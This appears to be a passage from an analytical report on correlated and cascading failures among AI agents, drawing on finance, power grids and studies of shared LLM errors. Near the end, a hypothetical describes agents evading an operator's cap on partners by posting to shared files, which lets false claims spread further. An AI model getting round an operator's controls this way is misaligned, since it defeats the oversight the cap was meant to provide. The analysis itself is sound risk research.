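Agents can fail together without being linked if they depend on the same asset, model, tool or data, which is called common exposure. Limiting each agent's number of partners does not address this risk, because it controls only the failures that pass from one agent to another. A map of who contacts whom leaves out these shared dependencies, so a cascade model run on it can make a system look safe even if a single company's outage would stop every agent in it.

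### The same average with a different risk

Suppose 100 agents never contact one another, and each fails on 1% of days, independently of the rest. On average, one agent fails per day. Five or more fail on about one day in 300, and ten or more on fewer than one day in ten million. The probability that all 100 fail on the same day is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Now suppose all 100 agents use one provider, which has an outage on 1% of days, and they fail only during its outages. The average is still one failure per day, but all 100 agents fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99.

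Neither population has any links, so a cascade model gives both a reproduction number of zero. Each agent also fails on 1% of days in both populations, so individual records look the same. Only a record of which agents failed on the same day would show the difference, and it would have to be long, because a provider with a 1% daily outage risk has a 37% chance of going 100 days without an outage.

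If the agents were split equally among four such providers, some of them would fail on about 4% of days, but all of them would fail on only one day in 100 million. That assumes the providers fail independently, which may not be true. Operators may also not want to use different providers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. This is an externality, as in the linking games, but it arises without links.

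### Banks that own the same assets

Economists and physicists have studied common exposure most closely in finance. *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios* (Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues, 2012) models banks that lend nothing to one another but own some of the same assets. Each bank divides its investments equally among its assets, and its equity is 5% of their value (a leverage of 20). A bank whose losses exceed its equity sells everything it owns. Selling a fraction x of an asset lowers the asset's price by a fraction 1 − e^(−1.05x), so selling a tenth lowers it by about 10%.

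For example, suppose every bank owns four assets and every asset has four owners with equal shares. A failing bank sells its quarter share of each asset, and their prices fall by 23%. Another bank that owns one of these assets has a quarter of its investments in it, so it loses 5.8% of its investments, which is more than its equity. Each failure that spreads this way can bring down nine more banks, the three other owners of each of the three assets not yet affected. If every bank owns five assets and every asset has five owners, the price falls by 19%, each owner loses 3.8%, and no other bank fails. But at a leverage of 30, equity is only 3.3% of investments, so these more diversified banks fail too, and each can bring down 16 others.

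Real banks differ, so Caccioli and colleagues calculate a matrix of the expected number of banks of one type that fail because a bank of another type has failed. Global cascades are possible if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the counterpart of the reproduction number, exceeds 1. If every bank's portfolio is known, each bank can be treated as its own type.

In their simulations of 10,000 banks and 10,000 assets, global cascades occur within a window of diversification, much as they do with interbank loans. Each level of diversification also has a critical leverage below which no global cascade occurs. The eigenvalue condition somewhat understates the danger because it accounts for only one failed bank at a time, while two banks selling the same asset can bring down a third that would have survived either sale alone. It also assumes that banks sell only after they fail, although selling earlier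 to restore a leverage target makes the system less stable.

Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2015), in *Vulnerable banks*, used banks' balance sheets to turn the theory into a measurement. They calculate how much each bank would lose if the whole sector sold assets to restore its leverage, and how much that bank's own sales would cost the others. A bank that has never lent to another bank can score high on both. These are estimates of what would happen in a crisis, but Caccioli's review describes a related model that researchers tested against real failures. Fitted to the 2007 balance sheets of US commercial banks, it had some explanatory power for the defaults of 2008 to 2011.

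Common exposure can also do damage when nobody fails. In August 2007, investment funds that followed the same strategies all sold at once (Danielsson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, lecture slides). According to Caccioli and colleagues, some of the funds had to sell although they were solvent.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Two agents that run on the same language model share its weaknesses. Using different models helps less than one might expect, because their errors are also correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question,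 they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Someone who checked only the providers would have treated these two models as independent.

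Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) used the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. Their score is 0 if two models share wrong answers only as often as these estimates predict, and 1 if they always do. It averaged 0.167 for pairs whose free-form writing had the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar pairs. Even the least similar pairs therefore shared more errors, on average, than the estimates predict.

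These correlations reduce the benefit of asking several models. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more agents could never raise that number above about 1.5 (1/0.68). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of that correlation is unavoidable because the study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing in common.

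Majority voting has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all five programs, voting achieved 24% of the possible gain.

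In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write the same missile-defence program separately, using different models, tools and programming languages. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 versions that passed an initial test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently. The main cause of these shared failures was that many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which isn't always the same.

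Ron and colleagues then let every group of three versions vote. Of these groups, 68% had no failures, compared with 56% of single versions. The other groups failed on an average of about 416 inputs. A group fails only when at least two of its members do, so these groups must have failed on nearly the same inputs, all among the 429. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made but left the one they had in common.

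### Are these shared weaknesses or hard questions?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question whether such results show that models are unusually alike. Two students working independently would also fail the same questions if those questions were hard. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in the data that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

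But Jo and colleagues had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so an error that all the models share makes a question look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. The correlation appeared only when they added models from other companies. They also prove that for any pattern of joint failures, some set of hidden question difficulties would make the models look independent.

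Models can fail together because they share a flaw or because the question is hard for every model available. Someone who relies on several models loses just as much either way, but replacing one of the models can help only if they share a flaw.

### An outage that stopped rival services

Shared infrastructure is easier to identify than a shared weakness, at least after the infrastructure fails. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, a database service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, began returning errors in Northern Virginia. PPC Land's *Amazon outage breaks the internet* traces the outage to a fault in looking up network addresses and counts 142 affected services. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025), users lost access to Snapchat, Venmo, Disney+ and two competing AI products, ChatGPT and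 Perplexity. An operator using one of these AI products as a backup for the other could have lost both.

The outage was a common shock for AWS's customers, but inside AWS it had some features of a cascade, because failures continued after the original fault ended. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says the database errors ended at 2:40 a.m., but connection errors in load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, lasted from 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m.

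### Telling contagion from a common cause

When many agents fail within a short time, the failures may appear in the logs to spread from contact to contact even if the agents never influence one another. Suppose half the agents run on model A, which gives a certain false answer on 40% of days, and half run on model B, which gives it on 2%. Each agent has one contact, which runs on the same model in 90% of cases. Agents ignore what their contacts say, and each day's errors are independent of the previous day's.

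In this population, an agent has a 35% chance of giving the false answer if its contact gave it the day before, and a 17% chance otherwise. This difference occurs only because a contact's error is evidence of which model the agent runs on, though it looks like contagion. Comparing only agents on the same model would remove the difference, since an agent on model A gives the false answer on 40% of days whatever its contact did.

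That correction works only if the observer knows what the agents have in common. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) shows that if a hidden trait affects both whom people link to and how they behave, observational data cannot separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions. Simple imitation among linked people can also make a behaviour look as if their traits had caused it. Agents in several of the experiments on link formation preferred partners like themselves, and owners seldom reveal which model an agent uses, so observers of a platform such as Moltbook are likely to mistake similarity for influence and influence for similarity.

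An experiment can avoid the problem by controlling what agents see, as Baumann and Starnini did by writing the prompts that told each agent how many contacts had shared a post. It can also isolate the agents. In the study by Ron and colleagues, agents wrote their programs separately, so their shared mistake cannot have spread from one program to another during the experiment.

During an incident, an operator can test whether failures share a cause or were copied between agents by repairing the source. Failures with a shared cause will stop, but copied faults will remain, just as a bug copied into other software remains after the original is fixed. In the experiment by Banerjee and Moghaddas, agents kept believing an implausible claim after the agents that had pushed it were gone, as would be expected of a copied fault.

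The effects of repairing the source and of blocking messages between agents depend on what caused the failures. The table is for a large population with ten new failures per round before anyone intervenes.

| Cause of the ten new failures per round | New failures in the three rounds after repair | New failures per round if messages are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Shared source only | 0, 0, 0 | 10 |
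| Half from the source, half copied (R = 0.5) | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 5 |
| Copying only (R = 1) | 10, 10, 10 | 0 |

In the mixed case, the failures still die out after the repair, so an operator who checked only the next day might conclude that nothing had spread. The operator can work out the reproduction number from how fast the failures decline.

A repair test can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that agents copied an error when they did not. An agent that stored a wrong answer in its memory during the fault may keep repeating it after the repair, and the AWS load balancers went on failing for hours. Blocking messages helps to identify such cases because it stops copying but does not clear an agent's memory. A better test is to repair the source for a randomly chosen half of the agents and block messages for another randomly chosen half, so that the groups do not differ systematically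 in which model they use.

### Can network models include shared resources?

Network modellers can capture common exposure by adding the shared resources to their maps. In a two-layer network, agents form one layer and resources the other, and each link joins an agent to a resource it uses. Caccioli and colleagues' model of banks and assets has this form. The 100 agents on one provider appear as 100 links to a single node, which makes the shared risk obvious.

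Simplifying a network of agents and shared resources by linking any two agents that share a resource can badly distort it. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) recorded which of Moltbook's 759 topic groups each of 10,191 agents had posted in. This gave 12,039 links between agents and groups. Directly linking agents that had posted in the same group produced about 32 million links, or 62% of all possible pairs, mainly because so many agents had posted in one general group. A cascade model run on these links would let one agent's failure reach most of the population, although posting in the same group doesn't mean that one agent affects another.

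A failing bank lowers the price of the assets it shares with other banks, so the damage passes from banks to assets and back to banks. A failing agent usually does not harm its model provider. The reproduction number is then zero even in the two-layer network, and the main risk is that the provider fails. Failures can still spread between agents if failing agents damage what they share, for instance by writing false entries into a common database or by flooding a recovering service with repeated requests.

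Including both kinds of links matters because they can be dangerous together even when neither is dangerous alone. The bank from the earlier examples has equity of 4, loans of 2 to each of ten borrowers and other assets of 80. It survives one default, which costs 2, or a 3% fall in the price of its other assets, which costs 2.4, but both at once cost 4.4 and make it insolvent. Caccioli's review describes a study of Austrian banks in which loans and common assets each caused little contagion alone but could destabilise the system together, provided the banks' assets were similar enough. A study of Mexican banks found that ignoring the interaction greatly understates losses.

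A two-layer model of banks requires every institution's holdings and an estimate of how much sales lower each asset's price. For AI agents, it requires each agent's model and version, provider, cloud region, tools and data. It also requires the probability that each resource fails and whether the agent has a working backup. A single layer of resources may not be enough, since two providers may rent servers from the same cloud company.

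Bardoscia and colleagues note that data on loans between banks are confidential and available only to or through financial supervisors, some of whom have recently gained access to daily cross-border records. No supervisor is known to hold comparable records for AI agents. Even a complete list of the agents' suppliers would not show which models learned the same mistake from similar training data. Operators can look for such mistakes by giving the models the same test questions, but they will find only the errors those questions bring out.

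## Do adaptive populations drift towards the edge of collapse?

Operators keep changing a population of agents, so a map of its links and shared resources describes it only at one moment. In some systems, such changes push the whole towards its critical point without anyone intending it, which physicists call self-organised criticality. If this holds for AI agents, a lack of failures would lead operators to make changes that leave a safe population less safe. A static cascade model would miss this drift because it treats the distance to the critical point as fixed.

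### Slow loading, fast release

The standard example is a computer model of a sandpile, which *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) compares with power cuts. Grains land one at a time at random places. Where the pile gets too steep, grains topple downhill and may make the next place topple too. Sand that reaches the edge leaves the pile.

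A flat sandpile keeps nearly every grain and grows steeper, while a very steep one loses more sand than it gains. The pile therefore settles near the slope at which one more grain can set off an avalanche of any size. This happens because grains arrive slowly enough that each avalanche ends before many more land.

Avalanche sizes in such a pile follow a power law at the large end. The chance of an avalanche larger than x is roughly

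P(size > x) = C × x^(−α)

If α is 1, avalanches of more than 1,000 grains are a tenth as common as those of more than 100. When toppling events are independent of one another, the probability of a large total falls exponentially with its size, so very large totals practically never happen.

The branching parameter λ, the average number of nodes that one active node activates, is a natural measure of distance from the edge. It is the reproduction number applied to any kind of activity. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2004) uses it for failures in a power grid. For λ below 1, each initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − λ) failures, including itself. The same sum magnifies a small modelling error near a tipping point. Self-organised criticality is the claim that λ drifts to about 1 and stays there.

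### A network that rewires itself to its critical point

The sandpile's layout stays fixed as its slope changes. *Topological Evolution of Dynamical Networks* (Bornholdt and Rohlf, 2000) reports a similar drift in a network that changes its own links. Each node is either +1 or −1 and receives signals along one-way links, some of which pass on the sender's state while others reverse it. At each step, the node takes the sign of the sum of its signals. The links change as follows.

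1. Start with random links and random states, and update all the nodes together until the pattern of states repeats.
2. Pick one node at random and check whether it changed its state during the repeating pattern.
3. If it stayed the same, give it a new incoming link from a random node. If it changed, remove one of its incoming links.
4. Reverse the effect of one randomly chosen link, as a source of noise, and begin again from new random states.

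With 1,024 nodes, the average number of incoming links per node settled at 2.55 ± 0.04, whether it began at 1.5 or 3. Larger networks settled closer to 2, the critical value for an infinite network of this kind. The fitted formula, 2 + 12.4 × N^(−0.47), gives about 3.4 for 100 nodes and 2.2 for 10,000.

Each node's own activity is enough to guide the rewiring, without information about the average number of links. This works because the chance that a random node is quiet equals the quiet share of the whole network, which falls steeply near the critical point. On Bornholdt and Rohlf's fitted curve for random networks of 1,024 nodes, about 98% of nodes are quiet at an average of 1.5 links and about 4% at 3 links. Additions and removals balance when half the nodes are quiet, at about 2.3 links. The rewired networks settle slightly higher, probably because their links are no longer random. In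 an infinite network, the quiet share drops abruptly at 2 links, so any rule that adds links when nodes are quiet and removes them when nodes are active has to settle there.

Rybarsch and Bornholdt (2012), in *Avalanches in self-organized critical neural networks*, tracked the branching parameter λ, the average number of other nodes that would change state at the next step if a given node did. Their rule kept a link change only if it made a node's activity match its inputs better. λ rose towards 1 in networks that started without links and fell to 1 in networks that started with four links per node.

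Where an adaptive network settles depends on which of its properties can adapt. In *Self-organized criticality and adaptation in discrete dynamical networks* (Rohlf and Bornholdt, 2008), nodes could adjust their thresholds as well as their links. Networks of 512 nodes settled at an average of about 43.5 incoming links per node, compared with 2.7 when only links could adapt, no matter how rare the threshold changes were. The number of links is therefore a poor guide to how close such a network is to the edge.

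### Blackouts in power grids

Power grids are the best-studied case outside the laboratory. Carreras and colleagues argue that rising demand loads a grid the way falling sand loads a sandpile. Demand grows by about 2% a year, which pushes lines and transformers closer to their limits. After a blackout, engineers study what happened and repair and upgrade the parts that were involved, and demand then grows into the new capacity. Most of the relief comes from this work, whereas in a sandpile it comes from the avalanche itself.

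Their data covered 427 large North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998, one every 13 days on average. The sizes had power-law tails whether measured by energy lost, power lost or customers affected. Blackouts also had mild long-term memory, with a Hurst exponent of about 0.6, where 0.5 would mean that past blackouts are unrelated to later ones. A simulated sandpile gave very similar results on both tests. Dobson and colleagues also simulated a grid with growing demand and upgrades, and its safety margins moved close to the critical point.

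The tail affects risk in the same way whatever its cause. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, extended the data to 2006 and estimated α at 0.8 to 1.2, depending on the region and the measure. They found that large blackouts carry more risk than medium ones in the western grid, because costs rise at least in proportion to size.

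### Heavy tails do not prove criticality

Several other mechanisms produce the same tail. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, trace it to city sizes, which also follow a power law. When failing lines split a grid into islands, the shortage in an island grows with its population, and the largest city usually dominates that population. In US data, α was very similar for city sizes and for blackout sizes measured by customers affected. In simulations where city sizes were evenly spread, the heavy tail disappeared.

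They also simulated the German grid. Even under heavy load, 90% of its blackouts involved a single disconnection, which looks little like a long chain of failures. The simulation supports their mechanism, but the grid is too small to reproduce the power law, so it doesn't test the tail. The sandpile account also has difficulty explaining the measured values of α, which are well above the 0.5 of a simple branching process at λ = 1. This mismatch is only limited evidence against the account, because the branching process measures blackout size in failed components and the data measure it in customers or megawatts.

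A rival theory, highly optimised tolerance, holds that good engineering can also produce a power law. If designers place limited protection where they expect it to do the most good, common faults stay small but rare ones can be enormous. Stubna and Fowler fitted a version of this theory to the same North American data, and the fit improved when they allowed for some misplaced protection.

The evidence from timing has weakened. Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, found that about 30% of blackouts fell in July and August, and that the waiting times between blackouts did not follow the exponential distribution expected of a sandpile. Carreras and colleagues replied in 2016 that waiting times reflect triggers such as storms, whose rate may change over time, and not the state of the grid. This is reasonable, but it means the waiting times can't support their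 own theory either. In the longer data set, the Hurst exponent for power lost was 0.60 in the east, but in the west it was 0.46, which is no sign of positive memory.

*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) examines failures of single components instead of blackouts. The timing of outages showed traces of self-organised criticality beneath a lot of random noise, but their durations fitted optimised repair better than self-organised criticality. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) concludes that there is too little statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves to a critical state.

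### Measuring the branching parameter directly

A more direct test is to count how many failures each failure causes. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) applied this test to 10,942 unplanned line outages that one North American utility recorded over 14 years. It counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous outage, and as the start of a new generation within the same cascade if the gap was more than a minute but no more than an hour. This gave 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped at the first generation.

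The branching parameter was 0.28, far below 1. It was 0.13 in cascades without bad weather and 0.55 in cascades with it. Part of that difference may not be due to propagation, because a storm can bring down several lines separately within an hour and the method counts them as one cascade.

The average also doesn't show that cascades become more likely to continue the longer they last. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found in the same records that the chance that a cascade lasts exactly k generations is proportional to about 1/k³. On that curve, only 17% of cascades get past the first generation, but 38% of those that reach a second go on to a third, and about 80% of those that reach a tenth continue. A grid can therefore be far from critical on an ordinary day and close to critical during a long cascade. The figures are averages over 14 years,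 so they do not show whether the grid was moving towards or away from criticality.

### Would operators of AI agents supply the feedback?

The analogy holds only if something raises λ during quiet periods and lowers it after failures. Operators could do both, because they have reason to give agents more work, more connections and less supervision while nothing fails, and to cut back after an incident. Whether this brings λ to the critical point depends on how large the cuts are and what triggers them.

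Suppose one agent fails each week, and each failure causes a random number of further failures, λ on average. Operators treat a cascade of ten or more failures as an incident. They raise λ by a small step in each week without an incident and reduce it after each incident. The table shows the λ at which increases and cuts balance.

| Cut after an incident, in weeks of growth | λ settles near | Weeks with an incident |
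|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1 in 4 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1 in 8 |
| 70 | 0.5 | 1 in 70 |

The feedback always leads to a resting point, but only one of these is the critical point. Cautious operators stay well below it.

The result changes if operators react only to cascades of 1,000 or more in a very large population. Such cascades go from almost never happening to being common as λ rises from clearly below 1 to clearly above it, so growth and cuts must balance near 1. Any cut equal to about 5 to 600 weeks of growth then leaves λ between 0.95 and 1.1. The same sharp change guides Bornholdt and Rohlf's networks.

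Small failures are useful warnings, and hiding them can be dangerous. Dobson and colleagues warned in 2004 that suppressing small blackouts could lead companies to run a grid closer to its limits, raising the risk of large ones. Safeguards that silently absorb minor agent errors might have the same effect if operators add load because they see few errors. By contrast, *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) studies maintenance strategies that suppress large blackouts by moving a simulated grid away from its critical state.

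The sandpile analogy also requires load to build up slowly compared with the cascades. Demand for electricity grows by 2% a year, and a blackout is usually over within a day. An operator can double the number of agents or switch them all to a new model overnight, so λ could jump from well below 1 to well above it with no warning incidents in between. For a population that changes this suddenly, overshooting the edge is a greater worry than staying near it.

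Adaptation can move a population towards the edge of collapse or away from it. Agents move it away when they drop failed partners, which raises the epidemic threshold, or let contacts lapse without replacing them. Agents that add links for their own benefit move it closer. In Bornholdt and Rohlf's rule, active nodes lose links, but on platforms such as Moltbook prominent accounts seem to gain them. If the accounts that spread the most also gain the most followers, activity leads to more links, and nothing in that process makes the population stop at the critical point.

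### What data would show a drift

None of the agent experiments covered in earlier sections followed a branching parameter over time. Niu and colleagues counted how many agents adopted each false answer, and Baumann and Starnini calculated a comparable number for four posts, but in populations whose links and rules stayed fixed. Those numbers can indicate how close a population was to the edge of collapse, but not whether it was drifting closer.

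An operator would need records like the utility's, with a time for each failure. Agent logs can often also show which message passed a failure on, which is better than guessing from the gaps between outages. To estimate λ, the operator would then divide the number of failures caused by the number of failures that could have caused them, separately for each month or quarter. With about 1,000 failures in each period, the standard error is roughly 0.03, small enough to tell a λ of 0.7 from one of 0.8. Estimating the chance of the largest cascades takes more data. Dobson calculates that 1,000 cascades give an estimate only to within a factor of 1.5, and the utility recorded about 480 cascades a year.

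Outages of a shared model or tool would need separate analysis, since they would inflate λ as storms do in the grid. Incident sizes alone would be weak evidence that the agents are near the edge. If a few agents serve most of the users, as a few cities hold much of a country's population, the number of users affected will have a heavy tail even when the agents are far from the edge.

If logs do not show which agents influenced which, an operator could adapt Rybarsch and Bornholdt's count by changing one agent's answer in a copy of the population and recording how many other agents change theirs. Repeating this with many agents every few weeks would let the operator measure λ without waiting for a failure.

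A rising λ alone would show only that the population is becoming more dangerous. Self-organised criticality predicts that λ climbs during quiet periods, drops after incidents, and returns to about the same value near 1 whether it started above or below that value. If λ returned to 0.5 instead, the feedback would be real but would not bring the population to the edge of collapse.

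## What happens when agents respond to the risk measure itself?

When an operator uses the measured branching parameter to decide how much work to give the agents, the measurement affects the system it describes. If a low reading leads the operator to add load, the parameter soon rises above that reading. Weather forecasts don't have this problem because they don't change the weather.

The Lucas critique makes the same point about policies. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in the 1970s, similarly holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Danielsson, 2002) extends the law to finance: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes."

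Most risk models assume that a bank can forecast prices but not influence them. That assumption fails in the feedback described earlier, where value-at-risk limits force many banks to sell together. Danielsson describes how the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40 in the Russian crisis of 1998. A bank that keeps its estimated loss constant has to sell 60% of such a position, whatever it thinks the asset is worth.

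This is a case of endogenous risk in which the measurement triggers the reaction. Danielsson's corollary is stronger than the evidence for it, though. It rests on some theoretical models and two crises, and Danielsson acknowledges that regulation played no direct role in one of those crises, the 1987 crash. Risk models were also unreliable in ordinary times. For one common type, losses exceeded the forecast 0.37 to 2.18 times as often as they should have, depending on the asset and the data used. Some failures in a crisis may therefore come from a poor model and not from anyone's response to it.

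### When does a model survive its own use?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the problem a formal version in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ be a model's settings, D(θ) the data that the world produces once people use the model with those settings, and ℓ(z; θ) the model's error on a data point z. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ*)

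In other words, it is still the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a company publishes a forecast of how many of its agents will fail each month. Without a forecast, 20% fail. Each percentage point in the forecast leads staff to check the agents more carefully, which lowers the failure rate by half a point. A model fitted to the old records forecasts 20%, the staff react, and 10% fail. Refitted to the new records, it forecasts 10%, the staff relax, and 15% fail. The next forecasts are 15%, 12.5% and 13.75%, and later ones settle at about 13.3%, where the forecast matches the outcome.

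If each point in the forecast lowered the failure rate by 1.2 points, every refit would overshoot by more than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data's response to the model is below a limit that depends on the error function. For squared error, which this example uses, the limit is one point of response per point of forecast.

A stable forecast matches the outcome it helps produce, but that outcome may still be bad. If a warning about a provider makes customers leave, and their departure weakens the provider, then a low forecast of its risk and a high one may both be stable, and retraining would give no reason to prefer either. An inaccurate forecast can also be useful. The company's first forecast was wrong by ten points because it had halved the number of failures, and an auditor who scored only accuracy would have marked it down.

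### Banks at the end of the year

The best-measured response to a risk metric comes from the world's largest banks. The Basel Committee scores each bank on 13 indicators of how much its failure would harm the global financial system, such as its loans to other financial firms and its derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other prices). A bank that scores 130 points or more must hold extra capital. This surcharge rises in steps, mostly by 0.5% of risk-weighted assets for every 100 points. For a bank with €1 trillion of such assets, moving from 229 to 230 points raises the required capital by €5 billion. The Committee measures most indicators only on the last day of the bank's financial year.

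Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tested whether banks shrink at year-end, when the surcharge is measured, a practice known as window dressing. Banks could also shrink then because business slows in late December or because other rules use year-end figures. The study therefore compared banks by their distance from a threshold that matters only for the surcharge, an approach an ECB (2018) study of euro area banks had also used. It used confidential quarterly data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022, including the years before the surcharge took effect in 2016.

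Before 2016, the year-end dip in derivatives was about 5% both for the 15 banks that were usually just below a threshold and for the other 55. By 2019 it had grown to more than 20% for the banks just below, and had hardly changed for the rest. With controls for size, business model, capital and country, the surcharge added 8 percentage points to the dip. Naylor and colleagues put this at about €30 trillion a year in face value, or 5% of the global total. The estimated effect on repos (short-term loans secured by bonds) was larger, at 13 points, but much less certain.

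The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, for two reasons. First, a bank that shrinks to stay under a threshold will usually end up just below it, so the behaviour under study partly determined which banks were in the first group. Second, the formula printed in the paper adds the falls from both neighbouring quarters but divides by the average of the two quarters, so a true dip of 4% would count as 8%. If the calculations used this formula, the €30 trillion should be about €14 trillion. A note elsewhere in the paper fits the ordinary percentage better, so the formula may just be a misprint.

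Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 13 banks in the European Union had lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020 because of year-end dips, and that three avoided the surcharge altogether. *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, the study by Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik behind the estimate, found that the banks mainly reduced their assets and liabilities within the financial system. These are the links in a model of default cascades, so a network built from year-end accounts may show the system on the day when it looks safest.

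Regulators have responded by changing the measure. The Basel Committee (2023) called window dressing "unacceptable" and agreed to consult on remedies. Its main suggestion was to use averages over the year, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB "Window Dressing"*. The Basel Committee (2026) published the final amendments on 16 October. In the United States, the Federal Reserve proposed in March 2026 to average some indicators and make the steps between surcharges smaller. On 1 December it still expected to finish the rule "shortly", according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

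The banking industry disputes parts of the case. *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, from the Financial Services Forum, a bank trade group, asks for direct evidence of window dressing. SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, a joint letter from several associations, argues that daily averages would overstate derivatives, because contracts pile up between the rounds in which banks cancel offsetting ones. It asks for monthly values instead. The objection is fair as to what face value measures, but if the monthly reading falls just after such a round, it will again record a low point.

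### Do trading halts attract the falls they are meant to stop?

An exchange may halt trading when a risk measure, such as the fall in prices, reaches a set level. If that level is 7%, traders who fear being unable to sell have reason to sell at 5% or 6%, and their sales bring the halt nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) derives it from a model of trading.

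In China, for example, from 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in a leading share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, each time reaching the second within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule the next day. However, a weakening currency and poor economic news were already putting pressure on Chinese shares, so we can't tell from the two closures how far prices would have fallen without the rule.

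Studies of many smaller events have had conflicting results. In *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), Cho, Russell and colleagues found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated towards the daily upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. In *On the magnet effect of price limits* (2007), Abad and Pascual found that traders in Spain became more patient and price moves slowed as prices neared a limit.

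The difference may come from what happens when a price hits its limit. A Spanish share went into a short auction and then resumed trading, so waiting delayed a sale only briefly. A Chinese investor who waited could lose the chance to sell until the next day. The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash would have given traders even less reason to hurry.

A trigger can also discourage selling. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, suggests that central banks commit in advance to intervene if prices fall by a set amount. AI traders that know this have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that profits only if prices fall further. Unlike a trading halt, which removes the chance to sell, this commitment removes the motive. But investors may take more risk if someone else will limit their losses, and Danielsson says the design has to minimise such gaming.

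### A cap on partners

The same difficulty would arise for an operator who limits how many partners an agent may have, as the linking games seem to recommend. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has ten partners, and an agent that reads a false claim adopts it with probability 0.15. The first agent to hold the claim passes it to 1.5 others on average. If the operator caps direct partners at three, then in a static model the average falls to 0.45 and false claims die out.

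The agents still need information from the partners they have lost, so groups of 50 start posting to a shared file, which the cap doesn't count as a partner. Each agent keeps its three direct partners, who are in other groups.

| | Direct partners | Agents that one message reaches | Average number that adopt the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| After the cap, as predicted | 3 | 3 | 0.45 |
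| After the cap, with shared files | 3 | 52 | 7.8 |

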